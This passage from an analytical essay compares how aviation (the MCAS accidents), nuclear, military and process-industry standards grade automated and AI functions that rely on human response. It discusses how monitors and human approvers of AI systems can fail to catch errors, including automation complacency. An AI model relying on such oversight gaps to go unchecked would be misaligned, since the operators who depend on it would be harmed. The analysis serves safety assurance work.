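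On Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for its full ten seconds, and the second time he took eight seconds. KNKT called this delay understandable, because he was reacting to the force on the column and had already countered it by pulling back. He had no reason to suspect MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the crew manual with the FAA's agreement.

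The activations also did not look like the runaway stabiliser that pilots train for, which moves continuously. MCAS stopped, could be overridden with the trim switches, and then started again. The noise of the shaking column may have masked the sound of the trim wheel. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control until he handed it to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that the regulations allow for a short effort with both hands.

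A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. They used the cutout switches, but only after 12 MCAS activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, and with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that added a description of the symptoms and an instruction to use the cutout switches. According to the preliminary findings the NTSB used, the captain partly corrected the first MCAS movement and countered the second, and the crew then appear to have used the switches. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column, and the manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. The flight recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about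 half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

Of the three crews that met this failure, one saved the aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but a rough calculation shows what rate would have been needed. Suppose a sensor fails once in 10 million hours and sets off MCAS every time. To keep fatal crashes from this cause to one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), crews would have to recover 99 times in 100. KNKT found that Boeing had assumed that crews were completely reliable, and that the required probability analysis leaves out human error even where the crew is the safeguard.

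### What investigators said about the grade, and what else they blamed

KNKT concluded that grading uncommanded MCAS movement as major led to a design that did not deal with it adequately. It thought the proper grade was hazardous, because pilots had neither training nor guidance for the failure. The NTSB found, more narrowly, that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the NTSB report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The JATR found that Boeing had used pilot action as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard or design around it, contrary to its own instructions.

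The investigators also found causes unrelated to the grade. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and KNKT could not confirm that the mechanic who fitted it had tested it properly. The previous crew did not record the stall warning or their use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log. KNKT's list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, includes weaknesses in the accident crew's flying, use of checklists and communication, some of which had already appeared in training. The MAX also lacked a working alert for when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

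Weak FAA oversight was another cause. JATR counted 45 people in the FAA office that supervised Boeing and about 1,500 in the Boeing unit that certified designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated the review to that unit. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian crew's role. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had played a part but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

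That may be true, but it does not justify the grade. A hazard assessment starts by assuming that a part has failed, whether through bad maintenance or bad luck. The repair shop's mistake explains why the Lion Air sensor was wrong that day, but not why one wrong sensor could bring down an airliner. The grade also depended on ordinary crews coping reliably, so it is not enough that a good crew could have coped.

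### What American rules now require

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. Two of them were to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and to make those methods part of certification. The JATR went further and recommended that the FAA re-examine every major hazard for which crew action is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic. The FAA was free to decline all of these recommendations.

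Congress made some of them law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act directs the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that want to change an approved airliner design. The rules must require them to assess the safety of each significant change using "realistic pilot response times", update the assessment if the design changes again, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. For critical design features, the FAA may no longer delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has checked and validated the assumptions about human behaviour.

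The law left credit for human response in place. When the FAA revised its general rule on system safety in August 2024, the accompanying guidance still allowed it, subject to the usual conditions on time, workload and skill.

The FAA's review of the MAX listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on how quickly the pilots respond, which is a sounder remedy than estimating their response time more accurately.

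Many functions will still need a person as the safeguard. MCAS shows that if one of them gets a lower grade because a person is expected to respond to its failure, there needs to be separate evidence that people will respond that way. For an aircraft, that means trials in which ordinary crews face the failure without being told in advance, along with every alert it would set off.

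## Nuclear plants: function categories and AI that informs operators

Nuclear designers also count on people to respond to failures, but they specify in advance which manual actions a plant's safety depends on and grade the instruments that operators need for those actions. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2020), the standard IEC 61226, sorts the functions of a plant's instrumentation, control and electrical systems into categories A, B and C, with A the most important to safety. Functions with no direct safety role stay uncategorised. The category determines design requirements such as how reliable the equipment must be and whether it must survive an earthquake.

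### How a function gets its category

Analysts first list and categorise the functions, ignoring what equipment will perform them, and then classify the systems. A category A function needs a class 1 system, category B needs at least class 2, and category C at least class 3. A system that performs several functions takes its class from the most important one. If one computer both shuts down the reactor and logs temperatures, the whole computer must be class 1, so designers have a good reason to log temperatures on a separate computer.

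IEC based this method on SSG-30, a 2014 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). SSG-30 covers everything in a plant that matters to safety, including pumps and pipes, and IEC 61226 applies the guide's approach to instrumentation, control and electrical power. IAEA's categories 1 to 3 correspond to IEC's categories A to C.

A plant must always be able to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material. Analysts consider an event that threatens these abilities, such as a burst coolant pipe, and work out which functions the plant would then need. The first goal is to bring the plant to a controlled state, in which it can do all three things for long enough to reach the second goal, a safe state that it can maintain for a long time.

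For each function, the analysts assume that it fails when needed. They rate the severity as high if the resulting release of radioactive material could exceed what the regulator accepts for a design basis accident, meaning an accident the plant is designed to withstand. Severity is medium if the release could exceed only the stricter limit for foreseeable disturbances, and low if at worst some workers would receive more than the permitted dose. SSG-30 combines severity with the stage at which the plant needs the function, shown here with IEC's letters:

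| Purpose of the function | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a controlled state | A | B | C |
| Reach and maintain a safe state | B | C | C |
| Limit an accident worse than the design basis | B or C | none | none |

Dropping the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction is a category A function. Long-term cooling, which takes over once the plant is under control, is typically category B. Category C includes controls that keep pressure and temperature in their normal range, so the plant seldom needs its emergency systems. It also includes monitoring that keeps emergency services informed during an accident.

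Two functions whose failures would be equally severe can therefore fall into different categories if the plant needs one later than the other. A late failure leaves the staff time to repair equipment or find another way to cool the fuel. This approach gives credit for human response, as with MCAS, but the staff have hours to act instead of seconds.

Unlike a SIL, a nuclear category has no target failure probability. The IAEA wants analysts to classify mainly by reasoning from assumed events to their consequences, and to use probabilities as a supplement. Earlier editions of IEC 61226 suggested that no one should claim fewer than about one failure in 10,000 demands for any single system, however well made, which rules out nearly all of the SIL 4 band. The IEC also has one software standard for category A functions and another for B and C.

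### Displays that operators must act on

IEC 61226 makes no general exception for functions that only inform people. The previous edition, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2009), covered "information and command functions" together, and the current edition still covers systems that enable manual actions to prevent or limit an accident. Under the 2009 criteria, information belongs in category A if operators need it for a specified manual action they must take to bring the plant to a stable state after an accident, and in category B if they need it only after the plant reaches that state.

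A burst steam generator tube is an example. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water from the core passes through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the other side. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and may escape to the air through relief valves. At many plants, the operators have to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it, largely using displays of water level and radiation. If the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe to run) relies on that action to reach a controlled state, and failure would cause a large release, the displays are in category A, the highest category, even though they only inform the operators.

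The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar distinction. It applies its strictest requirements for accident monitoring to the instruments that supply the measurements operators need for planned manual actions where no automatic control exists. Many regulators also expect designers not to rely on any manual action in roughly the first half-hour of an accident. Designers therefore have to automate the urgent actions, and operators have time to compare instruments before taking the manual ones.

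The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed how much harm a misleading display can do. A relief valve stuck open, but its light in the control room went out because the light tracked the control system's command to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. The operators believed the valve had closed, coolant escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

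After the accident, the NRC required every control room to have a computer display that summarised the plant's most important safety measurements. It did not require this display to meet the standards for safety equipment. The operators still had the fully qualified instruments, and the NRC wanted them trained to handle accidents both with and without the summary. So even for the same operators and the same accident, a display's grade can be strict or lenient depending on whether they have another reliable source.

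This is a sensible rule, and it would suit an AI system that summarises plant data. However, training without the display prepares operators for a blank screen, which they will notice. A display that shows wrong information is harder to deal with, because operators have to suspect it before they will check the other instruments.

### How much the AI decides

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to study how it could safely allow AI in operations that affect nuclear material. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), is advice to ONR and does not set rules.

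British nuclear policy requires developers of computer-based safety systems to show excellent practice at every stage of production, and independent assessors to examine the finished product. Adelard finds that AI weakens both kinds of evidence. Engineers have not agreed on good practice for training a model, and following it would not remove faults stage by stage the way it does in conventional software. Assessors can do little more than test the model as a black box, and it may fail on inputs far from any boundary they would think to test.

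Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby reached a similar conclusion about learned models, but Bloomfield also co-wrote Adelard's 2021 report for ONR, so the two opinions are not independent. Adelard proposes justifying the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI. That justification depends largely on how far the AI acts by itself, which Adelard divides into four levels. The last column applies these levels to a burst steam generator tube.

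| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides facts or insight and leaves the interpretation to the operator | Summarises readings from each steam generator |
| Advice | Suggests an action that an operator must review and accept | Recommends isolating generator 2 |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, which an operator can veto | Adjusts one valve within a safe range |
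| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex sequences across several systems, with little oversight | Isolates the generator and cools down the plant |

The first two levels cover advisory functions and the other two cover actuating functions. The levels resemble EASA's scale for aviation, but Adelard, unlike EASA, does not attach a ceiling for learned components to any of them. They indicate how hard it is to understand what the AI might do, and they do not determine a function's IEC category. If the safety case depended on the AI to identify the leaking generator, that function could be in category A whether the AI named the generator on a screen or closed the valves itself.

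Adelard expects the difficulties to accumulate from one level to the next, but its own analysis suggests an exception. A controller that adjusts one valve can open it too far or not far enough, so analysts may be able to list every kind of failure. They are much less likely to manage this for all the wrong advice a language model might give. The controller is still hard to predict, and Adelard warns that slight sensor noise may make it swing back and forth. But engineers can limit the valve's movement with a mechanical stop, and they have no equivalent way to limit what a language model advises.

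Developers can usually give a fully autonomous system only broad goals and a list of states to avoid, and they are likely to overlook some unusual situation in which a person would know what they meant. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions the system might take, let alone determine which are safe. Without that knowledge, a monitor could step in only after the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard would therefore limit full autonomy, in practice, to uses with no safety significance or with external constraints on what the AI can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends that researchers develop and try out assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting the fourth.

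### Why advice can be harder to check than information

Adelard's main reason is that operators can usually check information against another source. If the AI reports a rising water level in generator 2, they can look at the gauge. But to judge a recommendation, they need some idea of what the system might recommend and why it chose this action. An explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. Adelard thinks current "explainable" AI methods do not meet that standard.

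Operators may also give the advice too much weight, as experiments on wrong advice have found. Adelard lists several ways this can happen. Operators may assume that the AI takes into account everything they can see, or they may have learned to trust it on easy cases and then meet a hard one. A once-reliable AI can also get worse as sensors age and the plant's operation changes. Conversely, if a detector raises too many false alarms, operators may ignore a real one.

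The argument is sound for an operator with little time and no other way to test the advice, but less convincing as a general rule. Information can be incomplete, and Adelard itself says that omissions and bias can be much harder to identify than false statements. An operator can check a recommendation to isolate generator 2 against the written procedure, but if a summary leaves out a radiation alarm on generator 3, nothing in the summary prompts the operator to look for it.

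Some advice is also easy to test. Adelard suggests that engineers could run an AI-generated design through a conventional model, or try a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant). The AI may then fail often without much harm, because the checks will filter out its bad proposals. So whether someone can independently check the AI's output in the time available seems to matter more than whether that output is a fact or a recommendation.

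The boundary between information and advice is also blurred. Adelard classes software that highlights a person on a security camera feed as advice, although it recommends no action, but lists the synthesis of plant data for display as information. The advice label makes some sense because a guard watching dozens of screens will look where the software points, but a summary of plant data directs attention in the same way.

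### Three ways to justify an AI component

Adelard sets out three claims that a plant's operating company could make for an AI component: the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, other parts of the system will prevent the hazard, or the AI's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A real case would probably use different claims for different hazards.

The first claim is the simplest when the AI has a narrow range of outputs. An AI system might tune a control setting while conventional software keeps the setting within limits. If every value within those limits is safe, including in combination with other settings, the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. Adelard observes that the same would be true of a random number generator. British companies must reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they would also have to show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

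A company could also claim that its AI has no influence on any safety function, but Adelard warns that this independence needs very careful demonstration. Even if the AI only looks for patterns in logs and diagnostic data and cannot shut anything down, an operator will read the logs and act on them. Suppose the AI summarises a year of vibration readings from an emergency cooling pump and reports nothing unusual, although a bearing is wearing out. The engineers postpone the pump's maintenance, and it fails during an accident. An analyst who looked only at a wiring diagram, which would show no connection between the AI and the pump, might have left the AI's function uncategorised.

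The second claim relies on something other than the AI to catch its mistakes. Monitors can check whether the inputs are within the range the AI was built for, whether its internal state shows signs of trouble, or whether its outputs stay within safe bounds. They are unlikely to establish whether an output is correct, because if conventional software could work out the right answer every time, the plant would use that software instead. A monitor also can't simply rely on the AI's own confidence score, which Adelard says nobody should treat as a probability or use in a reliability calculation.

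When a monitor detects a problem, usually no conventional system can take over the task, so a person has to. Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants is for people to approve all the AI's decisions, or at least the key ones. But it cautions that organisations often put a person in this position as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors that are hard to spot. The arrangement works only if that person can tell when to intervene and can still bring the plant to a safe state.

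That condition is demanding because, according to Adelard, operators can take responsibility for the AI's output only if they can do its task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But companies may adopt AI so that they can employ less skilled, cheaper operators or handle more work than people could check. Adelard also expects some of the greatest benefits to come from tasks that neither people nor conventional software can do at present, such as predicting failures from very large sets of data. Operators cannot repeat the AI's work on those tasks, so the second claim is weakest for the tasks where AI would be most useful.

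The third claim is that the AI may cause some harm but prevents more. A robot that inspects a highly radioactive room spares a worker the dose, and if the worst it can do is get stuck there, it clearly prevents more harm than it causes. But if someone has to go in to retrieve it, the company must count that dose too. AI could also act as a second checker that alerts an operator when the two disagree, leaving the final decision to the operator. Even this could do harm, because operators who expect the AI to catch their mistakes may become less careful.

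As with EASA's proposed "net safety benefit", someone has to estimate both the benefit and the risk, and Adelard has explained why a trustworthy failure rate for an AI is hard to get. The claim is therefore strongest when the benefit would outweigh the risk even on a pessimistic estimate, as it may for the robot. It is much weaker for an AI adviser in the control room, because the adviser's worst mistake could contribute to a radioactive release.

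### What the regulators ask of people

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States addressed the problem of trust in a joint paper of September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. In a passage that Adelard quotes, they warn that people may second-guess everything an AI system does or assume that it is always right. If the system usually works well, operators may stop monitoring it, and then "the human is no longer an effective backup to the AI system".

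A safety analyst may therefore have to give less credit for human response as the AI improves. Suppose an early version gives wrong advice once in 100 cases and operators catch nine errors in ten, so one wrong action gets through in 1,000 cases. A better version errs once in 500 cases, but operators have grown used to its being right and catch only half of its errors, so the rate of wrong actions is still one in 1,000. The plant is no safer, but an analyst who still assumed the old catch rate would expect one wrong action in 5,000 cases.

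The three regulators suggest conventional software as a guardrail, better training, and new features that show when the AI is uncertain or performing questionably. They also want operators of AI systems to guard against complacency for as long as the system is in use. The guardrails and the training are reasonable. The warning features are less promising because they depend on detecting that the AI is performing badly. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the AI's own confidence score is no substitute. The warning may therefore fail to appear when the AI is confidently wrong and the operator most needs it.

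### An AI assistant at a working plant

Regulators are still exploring the more ambitious uses of AI through exercises. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project in which participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. The UK's ONR (2026) reported in May on a seven-month trial with industry that covered computer vision and data classification. No AI system took over a safety function at a working plant in either exercise.

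Neutron Enterprise, an AI assistant already in use at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, helps staff search the plant's technical documents and regulations, a task that the utility PG&E has estimated takes them about 15,000 hours a year. PG&E and the start-up Atomic Canyon announced in November 2024 that they were installing it, and called it the first on-site installation of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. The companies limited the assistant to work with documents, and it does not operate the plant.

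On Adelard's scale, this counts as information, the simplest kind to justify. Adelard says a system that only retrieves relevant documents may be relatively easy to understand well enough, but one that processes or summarises them is likely to be substantially harder. It also considers it generally impossible to eliminate hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) from large language models.

Suppose a maintenance technician asks an assistant of this kind how tightly to fasten the bolts on a safety valve. If the assistant returns a link to the current procedure, the technician reads the figure in a document that engineers have approved. If the assistant gives the figure directly, the figure may come from a withdrawn version of the procedure or from the procedure for a similar valve. A technician who does not check the current procedure will then fasten the bolts wrongly, on a valve that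 may perform a category A function.

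## Military systems: grading software by severity and degree of control

EASA puts severity and authority on separate scales, and a nuclear function can keep the same category whether it advises or acts. The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines severity and authority in one grade. Software that only informs a person can therefore need less evidence than software that acts alone, even if both could cause the same deaths.

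The standard dates from May 2012 and was amended in September 2023. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current version. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, by two Pentagon safety officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), explains that the amendment made limiting civilian harm one of the standard's aims. Neither the 2012 text nor the amendment includes guidance on AI.

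In October 2024 a Pentagon working group was still deciding whether to revise MIL-STD-882E or replace it with an outside standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). Its technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the group kept the standard, revision F would come out in increments. No revision F has appeared, and the Air Force based a May 2026 safety rule for one of its test centres on the amended revision E (Air Force, 2026).

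### The two scales

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of revision E, contains the grading rules. Software has no useful failure history for estimating a probability, so analysts grade it by how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has.

The standard calls an event that causes unintended harm a mishap, and it sorts mishaps into four severity classes. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work through injury or illness, or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. Each class also has an environmental criterion, and meeting any one criterion is enough. The catastrophic class is therefore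 broad, covering the loss of a ship with everyone aboard, a single death, and the crash of a $10 million drone.

The second scale has five software control categories:

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured way for anyone or anything else to detect a failure and step in before a mishap |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information that calls for immediate operator action to prevent or limit a mishap |
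| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that an operator or another system must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases, independent and redundant safeguards cover each hazard |
| Influential | Provides safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| No safety impact | Controls no hardware that matters to safety and supplies no information that does |

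The American armed services' guide *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) explains how to place a function on both scales. Analysts consider each way the function could fail and set its severity by the worst consequence, without reducing it for safeguards. Under the guide, human response can affect the software grade only through the control category, whereas in aviation a timely warning to the crew can lower the severity of a brake failure.

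### The criticality index

Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a failure could kill someone, semi-autonomous software gets the same index as autonomous software, even though something else has time to step in.

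The index fixes the minimum analysis and testing:

| Index | What the developers must analyse | Safety testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Yes | Low |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety | None | None |

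As the last column implies, a programme can go ahead without doing all the required work. Its manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the recorded risk. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but the standard does not require this for a medium risk. Less critical software therefore requires less work, and a programme can skip that work more easily.

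### Two steps apart, or none

Suppose an air-defence system has software that decides whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy could kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. A version that launches a missile by itself, with no assured means of stopping it, is autonomous and gets index 1. Another version only shows its verdict to an officer, who decides whether to fire. If an analyst classes this version as influential, it gets index 3 in the matrix, two steps less critical.

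At index 3, the developers no longer have to analyse the detailed design or the code. If a programmer has reversed a sign in the altitude calculation, so that a climbing aircraft appears to be diving, only testing is likely to reveal the mistake.

But the standard's definitions rule out that classification. Influential software provides "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for functions whose worst mishap is marginal or negligible. Information that could get an aircrew killed is safety-critical. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), co-written by two Navy safety engineers, reads the standard the same way. It concludes that software providing safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard must be classified as at least redundant fault tolerant,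 which means index 2, only one step below software that fires by itself.

Some advisory software is graded as strictly as software that acts alone. If a display warns of a hazard and the operator must immediately take a predetermined action to prevent a mishap, the display is semi-autonomous. At catastrophic severity it gets index 1, as autonomous software does. A collision warning that tells a military pilot to climb at once would fit this description, although a machine-learned version would be at the lowest of EASA's authority levels.

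The definitions also leave a gap. The air-defence officer is making a judgement, so the display does not call for a predetermined action, as the semi-autonomous category requires. The redundant fault tolerant category requires several independent safeguards against each hazard. If the officer has only the software's verdict, the display fits neither category. The cautious choice would be to treat it as semi-autonomous and give it index 1, because it lacks the safeguards that would justify index 2.

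The same question applies to AI that helps choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. If a model proposed a target and an officer approved it, a mistake could kill civilians. Under the standard's definitions, the officer's approval would justify index 2 only if there were also independent means of detecting that the target was wrong.

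### Whether less control should mean a lower grade

The case for requiring less assurance when software advises and a person decides is strongest when that person has time and another source of information. An officer with 20 minutes and a second radar may discover that an aircraft the software labelled hostile is an airliner, so fewer of the software's errors will lead to deaths. The lower requirement also gives developers a reason to build that second source, which may improve safety more than another code review. If advice needed as much evidence as automatic action, a programme would save nothing on assurance by leaving the decision to a person.

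Most of this argument fails without an independent check. The officer can still refuse to fire, but has no grounds for refusing when the software is wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an enemy anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, and the battery's crew lacked the communications equipment for a wider picture of the airspace. They made the launch decision, but their other sources could not correct the system's mistake.

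A second source of intelligence, even a good one, is useless if nobody has time to consult it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that concern from a hearing in Washington in September. An analyst who grades a targeting system from its design documents might find both an approval step and a second source, and class the system as redundant fault tolerant. The standard requires that safeguards in this category can respond in time. Whether they can depends on how many targets each officer has to review per hour, which commanders can change long after the analyst has set the grade.

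The software matrix also does not account for how often people catch mistakes. An Air Force rule for its test centre, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. An analyst who counts on human action as a major safeguard therefore cannot rate the mishap as less likely than "occasional", meaning likely to happen sometime in an item's life. In the military standard's general risk table, an occasional catastrophic mishap is a high risk, the table's top level. So even a well-trained person's vigilance could not bring a catastrophic hazard below that level. This limit applies to the assessment of whole hazards, and the software matrix has no equivalent.

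The UK MoD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* requires confidence in an AI system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but sets no scale. An officer who can't check the air-defence software relies on it almost completely, so the software would need about as much evidence as a version that fires by itself. This principle is better than grading by control because it depends on what people actually do with the output. But without a scale, two assessors could demand very different evidence for the same system. The American categories are easier to apply consistently, and would come close to the British principle if analysts insisted on the independent safeguards before allowing index 2.

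### What the guidance means for machine learning

Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote in 2021 that no guidance existed on how to analyse the safety of machine-learning functions, and that this would prevent the military from certifying them for deployment. The main obstacle is the code analysis required at index 1, because current methods cannot analyse a trained model as they do conventional code. For some designs, developers could in theory test every possible input, but this would take too long even for small systems. They concluded that developers probably could not complete the index 1 work for a learned function.

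The paper mainly advises making the learned function less critical, either by limiting the harm it can do or by reducing its control. For catastrophic hazards, it recommends aiming for the redundant fault tolerant category. It acknowledges that this is harder for AI, which is often the only part of a system that examines and interprets the data.

The Navy team tried out the analysis on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. Each robot follows satellite navigation until it is near the recipient. A separate function then hands control to a neural network, which has to recognise the recipient from camera and infrared images. Other people nearby may look very similar in profile, and the team classed delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic.

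If the network alone chooses the recipient and nothing can stop the delivery, the network is autonomous and gets index 1. The designers could add a lock that opens only when it receives a code from the recipient's radio. The lock would not share the network's weaknesses, and enough such safeguards could move the network to index 2. A remote operator who approves each delivery after looking at the same blurred image would add much less protection, because whatever misled the network might also mislead the operator.

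After a move to index 2, developers no longer have to analyse the code, but they still have to analyse the architecture and design. The Navy team lists as an open question what such an analysis would mean for a neural network that even its developer understands only partly. Requiring less analysis is reasonable if the new safeguards are strong enough to make the network's errors tolerable. If the designers lower the network's control only on paper, they avoid a requirement they could not meet, but the system is no safer.

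A programme can instead leave the work incomplete and accept the risk. In the paper's table of interested parties, the programme manager is "pressured to meet military requirement" and accepts the safety risk, while the weapon's user assumes that the AI is safe. The standard at least requires the manager to record the risk, and gives the users' representative a say when the risk is high or serious.

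General-purpose models cause problems earlier in the process, when analysts list a system's functions. The guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities says this list should cover what the system could do as well as what its specification describes. It warns that commercial components are especially likely to have hidden functions and advises analysts to keep a list of functions they do not want. This is sound advice for a commercial radio, but the list for a general-purpose model has no obvious end, so analysts would have to limit what the model can access instead.

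Later guidance has not settled these questions. According to the summary in DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command accepted in a 2024 briefing that its techniques and criteria for assessing risk need adapting to technologies such as AI. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety. It also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. This would help an officer question a wrong identification, but the requirement is hard for a neural network to meet.

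Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely. Eisner (2026) describes the office's October 2026 report in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

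## Process plants: usage levels for AI and a hydrogen-leak adviser

The American military grades software partly by how much it controls, while the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have proposed sorting AI by how it relates to a plant's safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. Their scheme is in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers any industry that follows the IEC 61508 family of standards, including oil, gas and chemicals. The report is non-binding guidance and presents the scheme only as an example. Even so, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, a set of slides for safety engineers, expected certification bodies to treat documents of this kind as required.

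### Six usage levels

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example at a chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network reads the pressure and shuts the feed valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, where it cannot make such decisions | A learned model looks for signs that a pressure sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Only in the development of a safety function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic, which then runs as ordinary software |
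| B2 | Only in the development of a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool writes the software for the shutdown system's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller regulates the pressure in normal running |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer estimates the plant's monthly energy use |

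The controller at level C does not act on the shutdown system but can raise its demand rate (how often it has to act). ISO and IEC use a change in demand rate as their example of an indirect effect. AI can also lower the demand rate. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further, provided the plant would still be acceptably safe if the AI failed.

Level D requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". ISO and IEC suggest a sandbox, which confines a program so that it cannot reach other software.

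### Technology classes and the combined table

The second scale describes how far existing safety methods can assure the AI. Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely under existing standards. A simple linear formula is class I if an engineer chose its coefficients by hand, and a learned model may be too if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned. Existing standards cover class II only in part, but developers can find further methods, such as additional testing, to cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods would yet reduce the risk enough.

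One component can contain parts of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while ISO and IEC expect a deep-learning model to be class II or III.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known route |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

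At levels A1 to C, the AI's behaviour can affect safety, so developers need a way to show that it behaves well enough, but they have none for class III AI. At level D, they only have to show that the AI cannot interfere with the safety function. Engineers can check a barrier between two computers by conventional means, so they can do this even if the model is opaque. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning while in use.

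Anyone with an opaque model therefore has a strong reason to argue for level D, where even a class II model needs much less work. In practice, a lot depends on the boundary between levels C and D.

### Where severity comes in

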